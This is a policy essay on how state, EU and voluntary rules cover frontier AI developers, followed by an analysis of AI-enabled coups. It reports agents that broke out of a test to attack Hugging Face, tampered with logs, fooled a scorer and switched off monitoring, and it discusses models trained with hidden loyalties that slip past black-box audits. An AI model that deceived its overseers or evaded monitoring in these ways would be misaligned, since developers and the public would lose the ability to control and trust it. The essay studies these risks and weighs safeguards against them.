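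| Law | Applies to | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents and risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
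| New York, RAISE Act | Similar developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
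| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model; report incidents; submit to evaluation by the European Commission | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

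Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and nobody in the state House voted against it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers could satisfy parts of the Illinois law by following equivalent or stricter federal rules, and that a new act of Congress could override state laws altogether.

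### The laws applied to the July attack

When the agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. KQED concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", and three of the four definitions of that term clearly do not fit the attack. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

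KQED's account leaves out the fourth definition of a critical incident. In the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an incident is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs and fool the scorer might qualify. The text excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, although KQED says the law excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and did not ask the agents to deceive it.

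OpenAI could still argue that fooling a scoring program is ordinary cheating, and that a break-in affecting five customer datasets is weak evidence of a danger to 50 lives. If the fourth definition applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report was due by August 4. The state would have kept that report confidential. From 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of such incidents without naming the companies.

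A later discovery fits the fourth definition better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. As far as the public account shows, the agents had not been told to do this as part of a test. The dispute would then be about whether the agents used deception and how much danger their behaviour revealed.

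Under SB 53, the state can also penalize a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. If OpenAI's framework promised closer supervision than its staff provided in June, the company may have broken the law even if the attack was not a critical incident. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

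The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack more clearly. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report such incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, undergo yearly outside audits.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois with California's 15 days. The Illinois deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the Illinois law had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack two days earlier, so a shorter deadline alone would have made little difference.

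Starting the reporting deadline earlier could have mattered more. If the takeover that staff found on July 5 had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, the day the agents got out. A regulator would have had almost no time to prevent the attack, but it could have asked why the tests had already resumed. The Medicare report would have missed a 72-hour deadline, and also a 15-day one unless OpenAI learned of the access on or after August 26. But reports under these state laws go to state officials, so Australia would still have depended on OpenAI to tell it.

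The EU's AI Act probably did not cover the research model, because it generally exempts models that a company uses only for its own research. The Act did cover GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI offered it in Europe. It counts serious harm to people, property or fundamental rights as a serious incident, but it is unclear whether the damage to Hugging Face was serious enough. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, expressly lists cyber attacks. It calls for a first report within five days after a developer learns that its model was involved, so the deadline in this case was July 25.

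The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, about three weeks after the attack. It can now demand documents, require access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model or hire outside experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission thus has both state access and state control, although it would struggle to examine a research model that never leaves an American laboratory.

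### Promises companies can change

Before these laws, the main safeguards were policies the companies wrote for themselves. Starting in 2023, leading developers promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to hold back if their protections were inadequate. A Future of Life Institute review cited by KQED found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

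Both companies relied on a form of the existence argument. It is a reasonable objection to a unilateral pause, but it also makes a company's promise least reliable when competition is most intense, which is when people most need it. SB 53 only partly solves this. It makes a published framework binding, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. A vague framework also contains little that a company could violate.

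The White House Accord of September 29 has a similar weakness. It calls for outside auditors, and one might well have noticed that OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June. But the accord has no penalties, so a company could ignore a critical report. The Illinois law at least lets the attorney general obtain the audit and seek fines if a developer breaks the rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The six-day METR investigation was a small trial of this, and it revealed facts OpenAI had reason to keep quiet, such as the attempts to tamper with logs. The investigators took no payment, according to noze. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

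Six days is too short to find out why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. On the LessWrong forum, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and a law to compel it if companies refuse.

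American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air crashes out of lawsuits for damages, so airlines risk less by cooperating. An evaluator inside an AI company cannot offer that protection. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore limit what the evaluator sees, or ask its lawyers to review every finding.

### Does liability come too late?

Fines and damages come after the harm, which is a serious objection if the harm could be catastrophic. No court could make OpenAI pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. Liability can still prevent accidents if companies expect to pay, but the amounts have to be large enough to matter to them. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $1 million about every 12 minutes. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for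 every $10 billion.

The fines in Bonta's case depend on how the court counts violations. He seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations he has named. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If the court counted each misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation.

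Bonta's request for a court order also partly answers the objection about timing, because an order could change how OpenAI tests its next model. But such cases can be slow. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000 under the same public nuisance theory, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. AI testing will be very different by the end of a case that long, so an order would come too late unless a judge granted a temporary one early on.

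A negligence claim would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The company has a good reason to test without safeguards, since it cannot learn what a model can do if filters block the attempt. But a monitor that only warns staff would not affect the result. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its product safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe. Together with the alert of June 27, this is strong evidence that a practical precaution was available. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, a company could take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm, and a victim who had to prove carelessness would get no compensation.

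Another obstacle for victims of a break-in is that California courts generally do not let a business recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. Most of the cost of a break-in is of this kind, because it goes to investigation and repair. One answer is strict liability, which makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposing that courts add punitive damages in small accidents to account for the larger disasters that the same conduct could have caused.

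Suppose a year of testing carries a 10% chance of a break-in like July's and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion more than the company could pay. The expected unpaid harm is $500 billion ÷ 100,000, or $5 million a year. To make the company bear that cost in advance, a court would add $5 million ÷ 0.1, or $50 million, to the damages for each break-in. The added damages would cost the company an average of $5 million a year, so it would have a reason to spend up to that much more each year on prevention. But nobody knows the probability of the disaster. If it were 1 in a million, the court should add only $5 million for each break-in. The law also normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages.

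Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (February 2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Supporters could argue that no company can insure against an unlimited loss. Nuclear operators won a limit on their liability for that reason, but they had to pay into a fund for victims, and there is no such fund in the bill's synopsis.

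Liability can also put companies that disclose failures at a disadvantage. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, though others may have had them too. OpenAI published a detailed account and faced two lawsuits that quote the failings it disclosed. Rivals could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose theirs. Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, but only if it covered incidents like July's and regulators could detect unreported ones.

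### Who pays the auditor?

Audits can find such failures before anyone is hurt. SB 315 bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and requires the developer to publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

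This has gone badly in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

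An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can reduce false reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

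A state could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Finding independent auditors would be harder, because many engineers can check a smokestack reading, but few people outside the laboratories can judge whether a frontier model is under control, and many of those few used to work for the companies or hope to. An AI auditor also needs a standard as clear as the pollution limit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a check on compliance with the act, which relies heavily on the framework each developer writes for itself. An honest auditor could therefore approve a developer that had followed an inadequate framework.

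## The risk of a coup with AI, by a government or a company

Audits, fines and court orders only work while somebody can enforce them. A small group that seized power with the help of AI could ignore them all. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, covers both coups against a government and self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes powers the law does not give him. Their scenario requires AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials and that outperforms the best people at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

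### Why a coup needs helpers

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators from the chamber. Within three hours, 190 members got in and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, credited the vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

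The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. But a plotter has to persuade many people to help, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plot. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) gives two examples of how much refusing can matter. East German border guards did not shoot the crowds at the Berlin Wall in 1989. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a missile warning station, judged a report of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command.

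Davidson adds an economic reason why rulers have needed their people. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that industrial countries gained from having educated and free citizens, which helped democracy to emerge. If AI did most of the work, a country could stay competitive without them, and a general strike would do its ruler much less harm.

AI could also replace the people who watch for dissent. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 staff in 1989. Patel estimates that a model could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras for about $30 billion a year. If the cost kept falling tenfold a year, as he assumes, the same monitoring would cost $300 million a year two years later. The government would still need access to the cameras, many of which belong to private owners.

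If South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had commanded obedient robots when he declared martial law in December 2024, they could have sealed the National Assembly before legislators arrived to vote against it. The Constitutional Court could still have ruled against him, but he would have controlled the force needed to enforce the ruling.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to power, which a plotter could combine.

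The most open way to stage a coup with AI is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to one leader. A president might tell the public that drones save soldiers' lives and that automated offices save money, and both claims might be true. The danger comes from instructing these systems to put his orders above the law.

Someone inside an AI developer could train a model to secretly serve one person while behaving normally for everyone else. This hidden loyalty would be hard to notice, so the model could pass its tests, and armies and government agencies could then install it. If developers used the model to help train later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, even after the person who planted it had left.

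Exclusive access to AI could let a few people stage a coup even if the model isn't disloyal. They would keep the strongest system for themselves, or use it with its safeguards off. Thousands of copies might work for them in secret as expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while everybody else relies on weaker systems. The group could use this advantage to gain influence over several years and stage the coup only when nobody could resist it.

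### A president with a single state project

Suppose an American president wants to stay in power illegally, and all frontier AI development happens in one government project of the kind some security specialists propose.

A president who wants to use a state AI project to seize power first has to create the project. Congress can refuse the money and the legal authority, and the steel seizure case of 1952 gives the courts a precedent for stopping a president who acts without that authority. Congress has the most power at this stage. Once the project exists, state control has removed the rival firms that could have refused to help him or built systems to match his.

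He then appoints managers who give him a version of the model that follows even his illegal orders. Staff could object, but state control weakens this check too. Employees with security clearances risk prison if they take secrets to the press, and they cannot resign to join a competitor. They can report to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, but a president may fire inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

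Next, the model replaces people in the agencies, the police and parts of the armed forces. Congress can attach conditions to the budget, but the administration can rewrite the Pentagon's policy for reviewing autonomous weapons. A private supplier might object publicly at this stage, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A state project would have no outside supplier to object.

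Finally, the president cancels an election or defies a Supreme Court ruling. Judges and legislators can declare this illegal, but the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. This weakness existed before AI, but state control of AI has made it worse because marshals, soldiers and clerks can no longer stop him by refusing to obey. Foreign governments could impose sanctions, but they would be very unlikely to invade a nuclear power.

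### The chief executive of a leading company

A chief executive who wanted to rule would start with far less power than a government. He has no army, and his company would have to pull ahead of its rivals. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. To gain a larger lead, the chief executive might keep his best model inside the company and use it to speed up research. Rivals are the main check on him. State access can add another by showing officials what he has, but the voluntary pre-release tests could miss a model he never releases. California's SB 53 addresses this gap better because it also covers internal use.

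Next, the chief executive has the model trained to be secretly loyal to him. The board could dismiss him, and the staff could expose him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for other reasons, but he returned within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board had the formal power, but the staff had more influence because the company could not work without them. If AI did most of the research, the staff would have less influence, and the chief executive would need to win over or deceive fewer people.

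An outside audit might help prevent a coup if its findings went to someone the would-be coup leader did not control. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards. A law requiring companies to send the findings to a regulator would strengthen this check.

The chief executive must then get the model into the armed forces and other important institutions. State control over procurement helps prevent this, since the Pentagon can test the model, buy from several firms and exclude a supplier it suspects. The supply chain act of 2018 fits a secret loyalty much better than it fitted the limits Anthropic openly declared. NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes would not cover a loyalty planted before delivery.

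The last step for a company leader attempting a coup is to defeat the state. Police can arrest him, courts can freeze the company's money, and officials can cut the power to its data centres. Foreign governments can do the same to its sites abroad. State control strengthens all these checks, unless the government's own systems already obey him.

### Comparing the two dangers

A coup looks easier for a government than for a company. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led by company executives alone add up to about 8%, mainly because a company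 must get past its own government.

These numbers are largely guesses, as nonplus admits. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years at about 10%, but that answers a different question over a shorter period. The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the percentages. One of the two largest risks in nonplus's list is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which safeguards in Washington would not directly prevent. This risk gives supporters of a national project a serious argument, because weakening American AI to prevent an American coup could help a foreign dictator.

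A democratic leader could also attempt a coup by working with a leading AI company. The leader would provide legal authority and soldiers, and the company would provide the model. Soft nationalization could make such a partnership easier, since it brings officials and executives close together while leaving both in place. Each would then have a reason not to expose the other.

Patel doubts that anyone is qualified to manage the development of superintelligence, and he doesn't think the weakness of the case for private control justifies giving control to the Pentagon or the White House. He rejects Ben Thompson's comparison with nuclear weapons because he thinks AI is more like industrialisation than a single weapon. When industry produced poison gas and bombers, governments restricted those weapons rather than taking over every factory. Patel would likewise ban particular destructive uses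 of AI and pass laws against its abuse by the state.

Patel makes an exception for a world where only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over. He agrees that this organisation must not be a private company. He expects many competitors instead, and calls this his main disagreement with people who want state control. His exception rules out a company having such power, but it doesn't show that a government should have it, because a president who took over the company would have the same lead and an army as well.

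### Whom should the AI obey?

Making AI obedient prevents some accidents but makes a coup easier. Patel asks when a model should defer to its user, its developer, the law or its own sense of right and wrong. He wants models to have robust moral convictions, so that they might refuse orders as the border guards did. He concedes that this sounds like the plot of a disaster film, and that people disagree about which convictions are virtues and which are "misalignment".

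Anthropic has tried to write such a refusal into the published constitution for its Claude models. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to help any group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, and makes the same comparison with soldiers and officials who refuse to take part. But the document covers the company's general models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it, so the rule would be of little use against a coup if the army used a model without it.

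Unlike soldiers, who may each decide differently whether to refuse an order, copies of one AI model will probably all make the same mistake. If they wrongly decide that a lawful order is part of a coup, a whole defence system could stop at once, which is close to what the judges in Washington feared in Anthropic's case. A narrow rule, such as one requiring models to refuse to arrest legislators or block a vote, would reduce this risk because models wouldn't have to judge every military order. Disputed elections would still be difficult, because both sides would claim to be the lawful government.

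Patel would let competing companies write different constitutions for their models and let customers choose among them. That would protect users from a single official morality, but a president could also be a customer and choose the most obedient model for his soldiers.

### Safeguards and whom they bind

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt safeguards before anyone has the power to block them. Companies can start some of these safeguards on their own, but only law can make them reliable.

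| Safeguard | Who has to act | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers for military and police AI | The government as buyer, or Congress by law | Suppliers, and a leader who wants one obedient system |
| Strong models for legislators, courts and watchdogs as well as the executive | Congress, with developers' help | Mainly the government |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Developers; Congress for state systems | Developers, and the government if the rules cover its versions |
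| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Developers; Congress or a state to compel access | Developers, and a state project if the auditors are outside the executive |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Legislatures | Both |

A hidden loyalty could affect every drone an army owns if they all came from one supplier, but only a quarter of them if the army bought equally from four, and the rest could resist. The Pentagon already uses several suppliers, but suppliers are not always independent of each other. If one company's model wrote another's code or supplied its training data, the same hidden loyalty might end up in both companies' systems.

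If the branches of government shared access to AI, a congressional committee could examine the president's budgets and orders with a model as good as his. The executive would have little reason to arrange this for its critics, so Congress would have to require and fund it.

Published rules help only if developers follow them openly. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that when a request looked like an attempt to copy Claude Fable 5, the system at first switched to a weaker model without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The company had changed what its model did for some people without telling them, although nobody was plotting anything. A hidden loyalty in a model would depend on the same kind of concealment.

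Auditors will need to see more than a finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty in a model and found that black-box tests missed it when the testers had no inside knowledge, while a check of the training data could find it. An auditor who is only allowed to question a model could therefore give false reassurance.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks from AI. An employee of a secret state project would need a separate legal way to report to Congress, and protection from being fired by the president in retaliation.

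Patel is wary of asking government for any protection. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that an ambitious leader could use them to ban any model trained to refuse illegal orders. Careful drafting of laws can reduce this danger. A law that requires audits and protects witnesses gives officials much less discretion than one that lets them approve a model's values.

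### Must one group be far ahead?

Critics can object that a coup would require an implausibly large lead. If rivals are months apart, each can warn the public about the others and help defend against them. Cotra replies that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would make this balance precarious. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth two and a half years at the old pace. Its rivals could speed up too, but perhaps not before the leader had used its advantage.

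The objection applies strongly to a company that relies on exclusive access, but less to a government. A president with loyal robots only has to be stronger than his citizens, even if another laboratory has slightly better AI. But he needs machines that can do soldiers' work in the real world, which may take much longer to build than software. He must also be sure that they will obey him, because a badly controlled system strong enough to seize power for him might not let him have it.

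### Secrecy and openness

People who worry most about Chinese spies want very few people to know how the best models work, but safeguards against a coup require more people to know. Every auditor or congressional aide with access is another person a spy could recruit.

A developer can publish a model's rules of behaviour, describe what it can do and say who may use it without revealing the weights or the training methods, which removes part of the conflict between oversight and security. Checking for hidden loyalties is harder because it may require the training data. A small team with security clearances could do it, as long as it answered to Congress rather than the president. Congress already has its own investigators in the Government Accountability Office, though they would need technical staff. Some risk of theft would remain, and someone who thinks Chinese superintelligence is more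 likely than an American coup could reasonably accept less oversight.

### Distribution and misuse

Giving more people access to strong models reduces any one group's advantage, but it also helps criminals. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, accepts that temporary limits on Mythos may have been right. It warns that gated releases and export controls could leave power over AI with a few companies and US agencies, while diverting money and attention from better defences. It also expects an open model to match Mythos within a year, so restrictions would work only briefly.

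The think tank would rather support open models and speed up the repair of software. It notes that the Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027. The think tank's advice is good for hacking, since no attacker can use a repaired flaw, however strong their model. It works less well for biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software updates. Open models also do little against a president with an army of machines, since citizens who downloaded them would still have no comparable force.

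Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest systems with several institutions that can watch one another. This can be done without publishing the weights. For example, a legislature, a court and a few competing companies could each have supervised access. This would carry less risk of misuse than publishing the weights, but the public would have to trust that the institutions were not colluding.
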